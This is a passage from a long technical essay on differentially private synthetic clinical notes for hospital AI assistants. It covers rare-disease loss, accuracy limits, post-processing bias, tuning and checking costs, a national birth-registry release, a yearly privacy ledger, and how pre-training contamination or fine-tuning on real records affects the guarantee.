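| 30–60 | 13.7% | 25.8% |
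| 60–90 | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 90–120 | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| 120–150 | 81.2% | 75.9% |
| More than 150 | 75.1% | 79.1% |

The clipping limit explains most of the slope, for the same reason that Grislain's assistant needs many documents. With a limit of about 0.11, each note whose prediction is certain multiplies the odds of the right token over any other single token by e^0.22, or about 1.24. Thirty such notes make the right token roughly 600 times as likely as any other, but Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so a wrong one is drawn more than 99% of the time. The right token has an even chance with just under 60 notes and is drawn about 99% of the time with 80. A rare disease may also fail at the sorting stage, since a topic word needs around 20 notes to stand out from the noise on the keyword counts.

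Mori and colleagues describe the loss of rare topics as inherent in private retrieval. If a system could reliably answer questions about rare patients, they argue, it would give away that those patients' records exist. For a disease with one patient, this is a theorem. Suppose the name Flumplenoxis occurs in Mrs Hall's note and nowhere else, and that no model could come up with it unaided. If her note is missing, the probability that the name appears in the released collection is 0. If her note is there, the definition allows a probability of at most

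e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

ε has dropped out. However much of it the hospital spends, and whatever method it uses, the name appears with probability at most δ.

If the name occurs in k notes, Dwork and Roth's conversion for groups gives a bound of k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound is 0.3% for five notes and 27% for nine. From eleven notes on it exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability. With the settings in Mori and colleagues' tests, it exceeds 1 at two notes. The guarantee they used therefore doesn't require a system to leave out a disease with 30 patients.

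In fact a simpler private method would keep it. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, describes a way to publish a list of the values that occur in a dataset, such as diagnoses, without knowing the possible values in advance. The program counts each value that occurs and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε. It then deletes every value whose noisy count is below 2 ln(2/δ)/ε + 1. The threshold makes it very unlikely that a value with only one record gets onto the list. For patients with one diagnosis each, the chances of a disease appearing are:

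| Patients with the disease | ε = 10, δ = 0.001 | ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.025% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.0007% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.02% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 3% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 95% |

At ε = 10, three patients are enough. DP-SynRAG needs about 60 because it uses the same budget to write whole notes, drawing every word at random from a huge vocabulary. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a list of names doesn't connect symptoms with diseases, which is what the doctor asked about. But a hospital with a few dozen cases of something important should still consider counting them before giving up on using them.

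### Patients with rare diseases

*Synthetic datasets for open software development in rare disease research* gives the official threshold for a rare disease as 1 person in 2,000 in Europe and 1 in 1,700 in the United States. A disease at the European threshold would have about five patients in a hospital with 10,000 patients. At ε = 1, no method could reliably include in the synthetic notes anything that only those five records reveal.

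Unlike the fictional disease Flumplenoxis, a real rare disease has probably appeared in the language model's training data, so the assistant can still give textbook information about it. But the assistant lacks the hospital's own experience, for example that three of the five patients reacted badly to the usual drug. It also may not indicate that the search found nothing relevant, because the search returns the most similar notes available. These may describe a common disease with overlapping symptoms, and the model will base its answer on them. Doctors who use such a system need to know that a disease missing from the synthetic notes can still be present on the ward.

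The usual solution is to pool records. If DP-SynRAG needs about 60 notes on a disease and each patient has one note, hospitals would need about 120,000 patients between them to cover a disease at the European limit for rare diseases, 1 in 2,000 people. Rarer diseases would require more patients.

Patients with rare diseases lose the most from the noise, but they also have the strongest reasons to want it. Rare diseases together affect a large population. According to the same article, disclosure can expose these patients to stigma, discrimination or harassment, and the small number of people with each disease makes them easier to identify. The same difficulty arises with real insurance data. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* found that results based on rare events were especially likely to be lost in protected data. It suggests that protected versions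 of small, detailed datasets are better suited to feasibility checks and method development than to firm clinical conclusions.

### Losing facts that 200 records share

Synthetic records can lose facts even when those facts are not rare. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) object to the usual tests of private synthetic text. Many tests, including the one Banayeeanzade and colleagues used, have a model sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, which a modern model can do with no training data. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the private records. Liu and colleagues built a test that can show this, using descriptions of invented creatures called Geminon that no model has read about.

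The collection has about 200,000 records, and each fact in the main test appears in around 200 of them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the collection, had it write synthetic records, trained a fresh copy of the same base model on these, and then asked it questions. The results with a model of 4 billion parameters were:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about Geminon | 1.1% |
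| Real records | 96.4% |
| Synthetic records, no privacy | 92.5% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 100 | 13.7% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 10 | 3.9% |

Synthetic text can evidently carry the facts. The private text also resembled the originals fairly well, scoring 0.73 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity, at ε = 10, compared with 0.83 for the non-private synthetic text. It had the style and topics of the originals but hardly any of the facts. Private evolution did no better. A smaller model scored 1.0% before training on its output and 0.2% after.

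The privacy guarantee doesn't require this loss. A count with Laplace noise at ε = 10 is typically off by a fraction of one record, which is accurate enough to distinguish 200 records from none. Fine-tuning the answering model directly on the real records with DP-SGD gave scores in the same low range, so most of the loss must come from private training rather than from text generation. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because names and numbers are hard for the model to predict, so they produce large gradients, which DP-SGD shortens the most.

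They didn't test DP-SynRAG, and the two experiments differ in ways that favour it. Its answering model looks facts up instead of having to memorise them, and an average disease in the medical test appears in about 1% of the records, compared with 0.1% for a Geminon fact. On recent news articles, where the number of records behind each fact varies, training on the private synthetic text beat no training only for facts supported by at least about 600 articles. Until a test like this includes a sorted collection such as DP-SynRAG's, the 61 to 67% is best read as a result for 8,000 short records with a lot of repetition.

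### Unlimited questions, fixed errors

Errors in the hospital's synthetic notes, like those in its published table of diagnoses, don't change after release. If the notes link a rash to the wrong disease, everyone who asks about the rash gets the wrong disease. Each release is also a single random draw. Across Mori and colleagues' five runs on the medical questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a hospital that releases once can't choose the best run without checking against the real records.

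The design of the collection also limits which questions people can use it to answer. DP-SynRAG writes one text per group regardless of the group's size, so nobody can use its output to estimate how many patients have diabetes. Its filter discards texts without a diagnosis, so the output leaves out patients who went home undiagnosed.

Users of synthetic data may not know how wrong an answer is likely to be, whereas someone who reads a noisy table can look up the noise distribution and work out a margin of error. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, warns that there is usually no guarantee that results from synthetic data will hold on the real data.

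Blum, Ligett and Roth, in *A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy*, studied questions that ask what fraction of the records in a table have some property. They showed that one private synthetic table can give approximately correct answers to far more such questions than it has records.

Vadhan gives a short proof. A random sample of real records, like an opinion poll, answers every question on a list to within an error α if it has about log|Q|/α² records, where |Q| is the number of questions. So a small table with accurate answers exists, although publishing a sample of real patients would not be private. The exponential mechanism therefore chooses among all possible tables of that size, including tables of people who don't exist, and makes a table less likely the larger its worst error. With enough patients, the accurate tables outweigh the far more numerous bad ones.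 Leaving out constant factors, the error on every question is at most about

(log|Q| × log|X| / (εn))^(1/3)

where n is the number of patients and |X| the number of different records that could exist.

A table with 20 yes-or-no columns allows 3.5 billion questions about combinations of values, such as "diabetic, over seventy and not a smoker". With 10,000 patients and ε = 1, the formula gives an error of about 31 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With 10 million patients, the error is 3 points. The number of questions has little effect, since the error is only about 10% larger for a trillion questions than for a billion. A later method that Vadhan describes, private multiplicative weights, keeps a running guess at the data and uses its privacy budget mainly when the guess is wrong. Its error falls with the square root of the number of patients instead of the cube root. With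 ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the error is about 17 points for 10,000 patients and 0.6 points for 10 million.

### Accurate tables that nobody can compute

Blum, Ligett and Roth set computing time aside. Their method has to weigh every possible table, and the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of columns. In *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, Ullman and Vadhan (2020) proved that some limit of this kind is unavoidable even for simple questions such as two-way marginals, which are the fractions of patients with given values in two columns, for instance diabetic and over seventy. Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, no differentially private program whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of columns can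 write synthetic tables that keep all the two-way marginals approximately right for every possible input.

Publishing the marginals themselves is easy, because a table with d columns has at most (2d)² of them and the hospital can add noise to each. The hard part is finding records that fit all the noisy numbers at once.

The proof uses a table whose rows are digitally signed messages, encoded so that anyone can check a signature by looking at a few columns at a time. A synthetic table that keeps the marginals must contain a row that passes nearly all these checks, and anyone can decode that row into a validly signed message. Either the message comes from the original table, so the program that made the synthetic table has published a real row, or the program has forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

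Hospital records are not made of digital signatures, and for ordinary tables programs often find rows that fit the published counts well, as the statistical program did in Nnona's experiments. The theorem rules out a fast private method that is guaranteed to be accurate on every table, so a hospital has to check accuracy on its own data.

### Questions that change gradually

Accuracy is easier to get for some questions than others. Ding, He and Zhu (2026), in *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries*, studied records made of d measurements, such as blood pressure and weight, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They asked for the average over all patients of a function of these measurements, and measured how smooth the function is by the number k of its derivatives that stay within a fixed bound. They found that the best possible error shrinks in proportion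 to

n^(−min(1, k/d))

apart from a logarithmic factor when k = d. Their algorithm achieves this rate, and a matching lower bound proves that no private synthetic data can improve on it.

Suppose each patient has ten measurements. For functions that are only guaranteed to change gradually (k = 1), such as the distance of a patient's blood pressure from a target value, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many patients. With k = 5 it takes four times as many, and for averages and correlations, which are smooth to any order, it takes twice as many. The theorem doesn't cover the share of patients over seventy, because that function jumps from 0 to 1 at age seventy.

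The formula gives the rate at which errors shrink as data grows, but the constants in front of it can be enormous. With k and d both equal to 10, the accuracy guarantee applies only above ten billion records. For a single hospital, the kind of question matters in practice, because a private collection will usually preserve an average much better than a sharp cut-off on several measurements at once.

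### Errors from tidying up

Cleaning up noisy numbers can shift them in one direction. Suppose the hospital replaces negative counts with 0, as it did for the rare disease in its table of diagnoses. If a disease has no patients, Laplace noise of scale 1 makes its count positive half the time, and the average published count is 0.5. Fifty such diseases would add 25 nonexistent patients on average. The count of 812 diabetics is effectively unaffected, because noise of that size is extremely unlikely to bring it near 0.

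Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto (2020), in *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy*, worked out when correcting noisy numbers introduces bias. They studied programs that change the numbers as little as possible to satisfy a rule, for example that the counts for a state's counties must add up to the state's total. If the rules are equations like this one, the correction introduces no bias, because the noise is symmetric and the correction preserves that symmetry. A ban on negative numbers does introduce bias, because it only pushes values up. In their example with census counts at ε = 0.5, the published figures for individual counties had a clear bias. The risk of bias is greatest when some true counts are close to zero.

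When the total is also fixed, the imaginary patients in the small groups come out of the large ones, so rare diseases look more common than they are and common ones slightly rarer. Vadhan's list of diagnoses has the opposite fault because it deletes every count below its threshold. A hospital publishing such a list at ε = 1 would report a count of zero for nearly every disease with fewer than 20 patients.

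## Which steps in a working system spend privacy budget again?

Between the raw notes and a working assistant, people clean the notes, choose settings, run the generator, check the result, correct it, build a search index and later add new patients. The post-processing theorem covers a step only if all its information about the patients comes from the private release, and such a step adds no privacy loss. Any step that reads the private records, or anything derived from them other than the private release, needs its own noise, and its privacy loss adds to the total by composition.

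The phrase "anything derived from them" includes indirect uses of the real records. Translating the synthetic notes into Spanish spends no privacy budget if the hospital uses a public translation model. If the hospital trained the translator on its real notes without noise, the translations may contain facts from those notes. A doctor who corrects a synthetic note from memory also brings in information from the real records.

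### Preparing the notes

A patient with many notes has more influence on the result than a patient with one, so hospitals often cap the number of notes they use from each patient. Ponomareva and colleagues mention one suggested cap, the median number of notes per patient. Computing the exact median from the hospital's files leaks information that the stated ε doesn't cover, though the leak is probably tiny. The hospital can instead choose a cap in advance from general knowledge of hospitals, or compute the median privately and add the loss to the total.

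### Choosing the settings

Developers must choose settings for every private generator. For DP-SGD, the private form of fine-tuning, these include the maximum length allowed for each gradient and the number of training steps. Developers usually try several values and keep the ones that work best.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give a small example in which the choice of a training setting reveals information about the data. They trained a simple classifier on 40 points and varied how heavily training penalised errors. Raising the penalty made the classifier less accurate, but when they added eight outliers, accuracy peaked at a penalty of about 8. Anyone who learns that the developer chose 8 can infer that the outliers were there. A developer who tunes without differential privacy can therefore leak information through the chosen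 setting, even if the final training run is private.

The remedy is to make each trial run private, but the privacy losses then add up. If the developer tries a fixed number m of settings at ε each and keeps the best result, the total loss is at most mε. When δ is 0, no smaller bound holds for every mechanism. For example, suppose each run scores either well or badly, and Mrs Hall's record makes a bad score e^ε times as likely. The best of ten runs is bad only if all ten are bad, so her record makes a bad final result e^(10ε) times as likely.

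The developer can avoid most of the privacy loss from repeated runs by drawing the number of runs at random, trying a random setting in each, and publishing only the best result. A poor result may then just mean that there was only one run. If each run is ε-differentially private, Liu and Talwar proved a total privacy loss of 3ε for one way of drawing the number, and Papernot and Steinke lowered this to 2ε with another, however many runs there are on average.

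Papernot and Steinke's bound for Gaussian noise grows slowly with the average number of runs. A method with ρ = 0.1 under zCDP has ε ≈ 2.5 at δ = 10^−6. Keeping the best run, when the number of runs is random and averages ten, raises ε to about 3.7, whereas composing ten fixed runs gives 8.4. The drawback is that the most likely number of runs is one, and with an average of ten, the developer would try only one setting 27% of the time. They found this a problem in practice, and at smaller budgets they did better with a Poisson distribution, which stays closer to its average. Their theorems also don't cover a developer who looks at each result before deciding what to try next.

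Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, reduce the privacy loss by tuning on a random subset of the records and extrapolating the best values to the full set. Tuning on public data spends no privacy budget. Some methods also need little tuning. Mori and colleagues report that one set of default values for DP-SynRAG worked well across their models and datasets.

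### Checking the result and running again

Suppose the hospital writes a private collection, compares it with the real notes, finds it poor and runs the program again. Nobody publishes the comparison, but it affects which collection the public sees.

Rerunning a mechanism until its output matches the real data can remove the privacy guarantee entirely. The leakiest mechanism that ε = 1 permits gives the true answer 73% of the time when used to report whether Mrs Hall has diabetes. If staff check each answer against her file and rerun the mechanism until it is right, they always publish the truth. Each run has ε = 1, but the whole procedure has no finite ε.

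The hospital can fix this by adding noise to the check as well. Let ε now cover one run together with its noisy check. If the hospital repeats the pair until a collection passes, and keeps the failures secret, the probability of releasing a particular collection y is

Pr[a run produces y and passes] / Pr[a run passes]

Removing Mrs Hall's record changes the numerator and the denominator by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the total privacy loss is at most 2ε, even if it takes a hundred attempts.

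Choosing among collections sometimes uses even less privacy budget. If the hospital has already trained a private generator, it can sample five collections from it and needs more budget only to pick one. It could score each collection by its worst error on a list of patient counts. One patient changes that error by at most 1, so the exponential mechanism can choose at ε = 0.5. If one collection's worst error is 40 patients smaller than another's, the mechanism is about 22,000 times as likely to pick it. With private prediction, each new collection would use the budget of another full run.

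A hospital can also set some patients aside for the check. Papernot and Steinke point out that the budget doesn't need to be split between training and checking if the check uses only records that were not used in training. If 9,000 patients' notes train the generator at ε = 3 and the other 1,000 are used only for a noisy check at ε = 1, the total is 3, because no patient is in both groups.

Publishing similarity scores also spends privacy budget, because computing them requires querying the real records directly. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) describes how leading companies give customers exact scores for how closely each synthetic dataset resembles the real one, usually as evidence of privacy. If a synthetic dataset contained a single note, the share of exact matches would reveal whether that note was in the real records. Adding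 noise to the scores would fix this, but scoring each new dataset would then spend budget, which conflicts with the unlimited data these companies advertise.

### A birth registry that counted its checks

In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health released a synthetic table of 165,915 births from 2014, with six columns including the mother's age and the baby's weight. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) describes how the two researchers designed the release with the ministry. They generated the table with PrivBayes, a statistical program, but the privacy accounting would be the same for a language model.

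The ministry's experts would accept a table only if it passed eight tests. One test required that no entry in any table of counts be off by more than 1% of all births. Another required that at least 95% of the synthetic births be matched to a nearly identical real birth, with no real birth used twice. This second requirement helped persuade the ministry's staff, who had distrusted synthetic data as "fake".

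All eight tests read the real registry, so all eight had noise, and their budgets differed widely. One birth changes a share of the registry by at most 1/165,915, so the test on counts needed only ε = 0.01. It gave a worst error of 0.44%. A test on the ratio between real and synthetic counts was harder, because one birth can shift the ratio a lot in a small group. Even with ε = 0.30 and ratios capped at 2, the noise was so large that Hod and Canetti lowered the pass mark from 2 to 1.4, to keep the chance of accepting a bad table by luck at about 5%. Comparing regression coefficients took another 0.43. Together the tests used 0.99, and the generator used 4. The program tried random settings until a table passed, which doubles the loss:

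2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98

Before using the registry, they tested the settings on public American birth records and kept only those that passed at least 10% of the time. If the real registry behaved similarly, the program would need an average of at most about ten attempts. Adding up the privacy loss from ten attempts would give 49.9. The public trial also guarded against a search that never ends because no setting can pass.

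The 9.98 leaves out two steps. First, the program deleted implausible records, such as those of mothers under 20 with more than three births. Hod and Canetti acknowledge that one of them and a ministry official added deletion rules after looking at the raw data. Second, they treated the exact number of births left after this cleaning as public, although Israel's statistics office publishes the total number of births and not the number left after cleaning. The rules removed under 1.5% of the records, so the leak is probably small, but the privacy guarantee starts only after the cleaning.

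After the release, Hod and Canetti noticed that the program had recalculated the regression on the real births in every attempt. Calculating it once at the start would have avoided doubling its privacy loss and reduced the total to 9.55. They couldn't rerun the program with this change, because the second run's loss would have added to the first's, and the total would have been more than they and the ministry would accept.

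### Making the totals match

A hospital may also want its noisy figures to agree with a total it knows exactly. Suppose 100 patients took a test, and 60 were positive and 40 negative. The noisy counts are 63 and 41, which add up to 104, so a clerk subtracts 2 from each and publishes 61 and 39. This adjustment starts from the noisy counts, so it looks like post-processing, but it also uses the exact total.

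Gong and Meng (2020), in *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure*, argue that the post-processing theorem doesn't cover the clerk's correction. The clerk made the noisy counts add up to 100, a total taken from the real records, so a reader who had only the noisy counts couldn't have made the same correction. If Mrs Hall hadn't taken the test, the clerk would have made the counts add up to 99. The theorem's proof applies the same function to the outputs from both datasets, but the clerk's correction is a different function for each.

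How the clerk's correction affects privacy depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If neighbours differ by adding or removing a patient, the published counts add up to 100 with probability 1 when Mrs Hall is in the data and with probability 0 when she isn't. Differential privacy would then require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which fails for any δ below 1. If neighbours differ by swapping one patient for another, both have 100 patients, and Gong and Meng prove that the correction keeps the original ε. They stress that each kind of correction needs its own proof.

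Gong and Meng also give an example in which the correction removes all the noise. An agency wants to publish how many groups of ten it would take to hold everyone with a certain trait, rounding up. The true answer is 5, and the agency must disclose that the number of people is between 41 and 50. However much noise it adds, correcting the result to fit that disclosure always gives 5. If exactly 50 people have the trait, one more would make the answer 6, so someone who knows about those 50 can work out whether Mrs Hall has it too. Gong and Meng point out that the guarantee now covers only comparisons between datasets that agree with the disclosure, and does not protect against what the disclosure itself reveals.

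Their alternative is to draw noise only from the combinations that make the counts add up to the correct total. This at most doubles ε, for the same reason that rerunning until a collection passes at most doubles it. In the example with 100 patients, ε doesn't increase, and at ε = 1 the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 2 for the clerk's correction.

The US Census Bureau must by law publish exact state populations, so it can't add noise to them. A hospital can usually release a noisy total instead and count that release against its privacy budget. It can then adjust its other noisy counts to match that total without using any more of the budget.

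### What costs nothing

Most steps in turning a release into an assistant use only the release, so they spend no additional privacy budget. The hospital can translate the synthetic notes, split them into passages, embed and index them, and train a small model on them. It can also filter them by public criteria, as Mori and colleagues do when they discard texts without a diagnosis.

The Israeli release included a step that used no privacy budget. Ministry officials insisted that no row in a public table could be unique, even a synthetic one, because people would mistake a unique row for a real person. The program therefore duplicated some of the rare synthetic rows and dropped the rest. This step doesn't strengthen the mathematical guarantee.

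Whether a step spends privacy budget can depend on where its rules came from. A filter that deletes synthetic patients over 120 years old spends none, because the limit comes from common knowledge about human lifespans. If staff instead set the limit at 96 because they see that the hospital has no older patients, the filter discloses the age of the hospital's oldest patient.

### New patients and other teams

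Mori and colleagues note that a synthetic collection has to be refreshed when the underlying notes change. DP-SynRAG writes one text for each group of notes on a topic, and it can update the collection without retraining a model by rewriting only the texts for the affected groups. But rewriting a text means reading the group's old notes again, so patients whose notes were already there lose more privacy. The choice of which texts to rewrite also depends on the new notes. If only the text on epilepsy changes on Tuesday, readers can guess that a note about epilepsy arrived on Monday. Rewriting every text on a fixed date avoids this but increases every patient's privacy loss.

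The hospital could instead write each quarter's texts only from that quarter's new patients and add these to the existing texts. Each patient then contributes to only one release, so by parallel composition the total stays at the ε of a single release. This works poorly when few patients are new. DP-SynRAG needs about 60 notes on a disease, which is 0.6% of 10,000 new patients but 6% of 1,000.

Other departments may also release data about the same patients. If the pharmacy publishes a table at ε = 1, researchers train a generator at ε = 4 and the assistant's developers write a collection at ε = 5, simple addition gives a bound of ε = 10 for a patient in all three. Each team can use its own release without limit, but someone has to add up the three. The sum is valid only if all three use the same privacy unit, because an ε per note can't be added to an ε per patient. If the teams worked from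 one shared release at ε = 5, the total would stay at 5.

### When the synthetic notes have no answer

Developers may want the assistant to search the real notes when the synthetic ones contain nothing relevant. Deciding when to do this uses no privacy budget if the decision depends only on how well the synthetic notes match the question. Answering from the real notes does use budget, as does every answer from Grislain's assistant.

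It would also often be useless, because the synthetic notes and Grislain's assistant both fail mostly on rare conditions, so the hospital would be using privacy budget on the answers most likely to be wrong.

A doctor treating Mrs Hall can open her file, as doctors do now. Ordinary access rules, not differential privacy, protect her there. The assistant must keep what it tells her doctor out of the shared collection, because a saved answer taken from her file would reach everyone who searches that collection.

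### One year's ledger

Suppose the hospital counts everything about one patient as a unit, sets δ = 10^−5 and keeps its accounts in ρ, the quantity that adds up under zCDP. The first collection uses ρ = 0.5. The hospital then compares 20 counts in it with the real notes, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 patients. Each comparison uses 1/(2 × 20²) = 0.00125, so the check uses 0.025. Every three months the hospital rebuilds the collection from all its notes and checks it again. For a patient whose notes are there all year, the accounts look like this:

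| Step | Reads the real notes? | ρ used | Total ε so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose settings on public medical text | No | 0 | 0 |
| January: write the collection | Yes | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| January: check 20 counts | Yes | 0.025 | 5.4 |
| Translate, embed and index the collection | No | 0 | 5.4 |
| April: rebuild and check | Yes | 0.525 | 8.0 |
| July: rebuild and check | Yes | 0.525 | 10.1 |
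| October: rebuild and check | Yes | 0.525 | 11.9 |
| Answer 11,000 questions during the year | No | 0 | 11.9 |

The total ε passes 10 in July, and Ponomareva and colleagues say a guarantee above 10 means little on its own. To end the year at 10, the hospital can use a ρ of about 0.39 each quarter, which is ε = 4.6 for a single release. Alternatively, it can write each refresh only from patients with new notes that quarter and let no patient contribute to more than two of the year's four collections, which caps the total at 8.0.

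Falling back on the real notes to answer questions would account for most of the year's privacy loss. Two such answers a week at ε = 1 each would raise the year's total ε from 11.9 to about 104.

Privacy loss carries over from one year to the next, so if the hospital repeats the same schedule with the same patients for a second year, the total reaches about 18.

The ε calculated for training may be too low. Many training programs shuffle the records and go through them in order, but their developers calculate ε as if each batch were an independent random sample. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work finding that the true ε can be up to four times the calculated one.

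To keep such accounts, the hospital has to know where every dataset came from. In the July 2026 journal version of their guide, Ponomareva and colleagues call for lineage tracking, or recording the origin and use of private synthetic data. They describe it as a critical part of such systems that earlier work had discussed too little. They also advise publishing any compromise over the privacy unit along with the data. A useful record would list the source notes, the privacy unit, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the ε and δ, and every check that used the real notes.

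Without such a record, staff can't tell which files are safe to use. A researcher might find two similar-looking folders of synthetic notes on a shared drive, one from a differentially private generator and the other from a language model that rewrote real notes one by one. A model trained on both has no differential privacy guarantee for the patients in the second folder, whatever the ε of the first.

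## Does the guarantee hold if the language model had already seen the records?

The hospital's ledger lists every step in which its own programs read the real notes, but nothing that happened before the hospital obtained its language model. The model's developers trained it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text may concern the hospital's patients. Mrs Hall may have described her illness on a patients' forum, her doctor may have published the case in a journal, or a thief may have posted stolen notes. Researchers call the presence of supposedly private records in this first training corpus *pre-training contamination*, and the ε of the synthetic notes doesn't account for it.

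### What the theorem needs

Under the post-processing theorem, a model can process a private release safely if the later steps reach the private records only through the release. The theorem does not require the model's weights to be independent of the patients' data.

Let w stand for the model's weights, M_w for the mechanism that writes the synthetic notes with this model, and f_w for everything the assistant does with them afterwards. If M_w is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every possible w, then for every fixed w

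Pr[f_w(M_w(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f_w(M_w(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The same weights w appear on both sides of the inequality, so it holds whether they came from random numbers, from a corpus that never mentions Mrs Hall, or from one that contains her whole file. D′ differs from D only in lacking her record, so anything the model memorised about her elsewhere is present on both sides.

The differential privacy inequality can fail if removing a patient's record from the hospital's dataset would also have changed a model's weights. One side of the inequality would then have weights w and the other different weights w′, and the theorem doesn't relate the two. So for any model in the system, the hospital has to ask whether the weights would have been the same without that record in the dataset.

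### A corpus without the patients

If the corpus contains nothing about the hospital's patients, the stated ε limits what the assistant can reveal about Mrs Hall, apart from general findings that would apply to her anyway. The model also uses its medical knowledge in its answers, but none of that knowledge came from data about her.

A hospital can seldom confirm whether a model was trained on its records, because the developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data. Dates help a little, since a model whose training data ends before the hospital wrote its first note can't have been trained on the notes. It may still have been trained on information about the same patients, because this year's note often repeats a history that someone posted years ago.

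If the corpus is public, the hospital can search it for copies of its notes. The search has to run inside the hospital, because sending the notes to an outside search service would disclose them. The search also uses the real records, so if the hospital chooses a model based on the result, it needs to add noise to the result first. At ε = 0.1, the noise on a count of patients with matching notes has a standard deviation of 14, which is small enough to tell a handful of matches from thousands. A search for exact copies will miss paraphrases and Mrs Hall's forum posts.

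### A copy in the corpus

Suppose the corpus contains a copy of Mrs Hall's note, and the model memorised it. When someone asks what illness she has, the assistant answers "Huntington's disease" every time. The probability of that answer is 1 whether or not her record is in the hospital's dataset. The ratio is therefore 1, and on this question the system satisfies the definition with ε = 0, even though everyone who asks learns her diagnosis.

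The guarantee holds, but it covers only what the hospital added by using her record. Asking the assistant more questions does not increase ε. However, the guarantee does not limit how much the assistant reveals about her in total, and each new question is another chance to extract the copy of her record that the model had already seen.

The hospital's use of her record can also strengthen a trace of it that was already in the language model. If the synthetic notes would mention her disease with probability p when the hospital leaves out her record, they mention it with probability at most e^ε · p + δ when the hospital includes it. At ε = 1, the probability can rise from 1% to 2.7%, or from 20% to 54%. At ε = 4, it can rise from 1% to 55%. For a fact that only her note contains, p is normally 0, but it can be well above 0 if the model's training corpus included a copy of the note.

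To bound Mrs Hall's total exposure, the developers would have to bound the pre-training too. Suppose they had pre-trained the model with differential privacy, at (ε₀, δ₀) for everything the corpus contains about one person. If both δ values are 0, removing Mrs Hall from the corpus changes the probability of any particular weights by a factor of at most e^ε₀. For given weights, removing her from the hospital's dataset changes the probability of any release by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing her from both therefore changes the probability of any release by a factor of at most e^(ε₀+ε). In general, the total guarantee is (ε₀ + ε, δ₀ + δ). With ε₀ = 2 and ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a belief of 50% can reach 95%, compared with 73% for the release alone. Ordinary pre-training has no known finite ε₀, so the total has no known bound.

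### A model fine-tuned on the real notes

The hospital may also have caused the problem itself. It might have fine-tuned a model on its real notes, without adding noise, for an internal tool, and later used that model to tidy up its synthetic notes.

A language model that has already seen the records can break the guarantee. For example, the hospital releases whether Mrs Hall has diabetes, giving the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one otherwise. If her true answer changed, the probability of a released "yes" would change between 3/4 and 1/4, a factor of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that she has diabetes can become 75% sure. The hospital then asks the fine-tuned model to correct any mistakes. The model has memorised her file, so it turns every false answer back into the true one, and the final text is always right. If her file had contained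 the opposite answer, the hospital would have trained a different model, which would have restored that answer instead, so no finite ε covers the final text.

A model with a poorer memory undoes only part of the noise:

| Share of false answers the model corrects | Final answer is true | Actual ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 1.1 |
| Half | 87.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 97.5% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 99.75% | 6.0 |
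| All | 100% | No finite value |

Differential privacy is a property of the hospital's whole procedure, including the fine-tuning that made these weights from the records. The inequality holds for these weights, as it does for any fixed weights, but that is not enough to establish the guarantee for the whole procedure. A copy of a record that reached the corpus from a forum or a journal is different, because it would have been there whatever the hospital's dataset contained. The assistant may give the same answer about Mrs Hall in both situations, but the answer depends on the hospital's own records only when the hospital fine-tuned the model on them.

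So it matters how a copy reached the corpus. If the developers got the notes from the hospital under a licence, removing Mrs Hall from the hospital's dataset would also have removed her from the corpus. The same applies if staff pasted notes into a chat service whose provider trains on conversations, and the hospital later used that provider's next model. In either case the hospital is no better off than if it had fine-tuned the model itself.

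The hospital can avoid this by tidying the notes with a model that never saw them, or it can fine-tune the model with differential privacy at some ε₁ and report the sum, here ln 3 + ε₁.

Restoring the original text is harmless when only the document's owner sees the result. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for asking a remote language model about a long confidential document. A program on the user's own computer randomly replaces words before sending the document and keeps a table of the replacements. The remote model answers from the altered text, and the local program uses the table to restore the original words in the answer. Liu and colleagues claim a guarantee only for what the remote model's operator sees, which depends on the document only through the altered text. The restored answer has no such guarantee, so a hospital that gave restored answers to outsiders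 would be removing the noise it had added, just as the fine-tuned model does.

### The same model as generator

A memorised note does more lasting damage if the model that memorised it writes the synthetic collection. None of the usual methods can protect the real notes if the hospital fine-tuned the generator on them without noise. In private evolution, such a generator would include near-copies of real notes among its candidates, and Mrs Hall's real note would vote for its own near-copy. The noise hides her vote, but the candidate already contains details from her note. In private fine-tuning, the noise covers only the changes to the starting weights, which already encode her note. Some versions of private prediction draw predictable tokens from a public prompt without counting them against the privacy budget, on the assumption that a model without real notes in its prompt reveals nothing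 about them, which is false for a model that has memorised them.

If the generator's only exposure to the records was a copy in its pre-training corpus, the release satisfies its stated ε, because the inequality holds for a fixed w. But the collection may still contain the memorised text.

| What the model met earlier | Used as generator | Used as answering model |
| --- | --- | --- |
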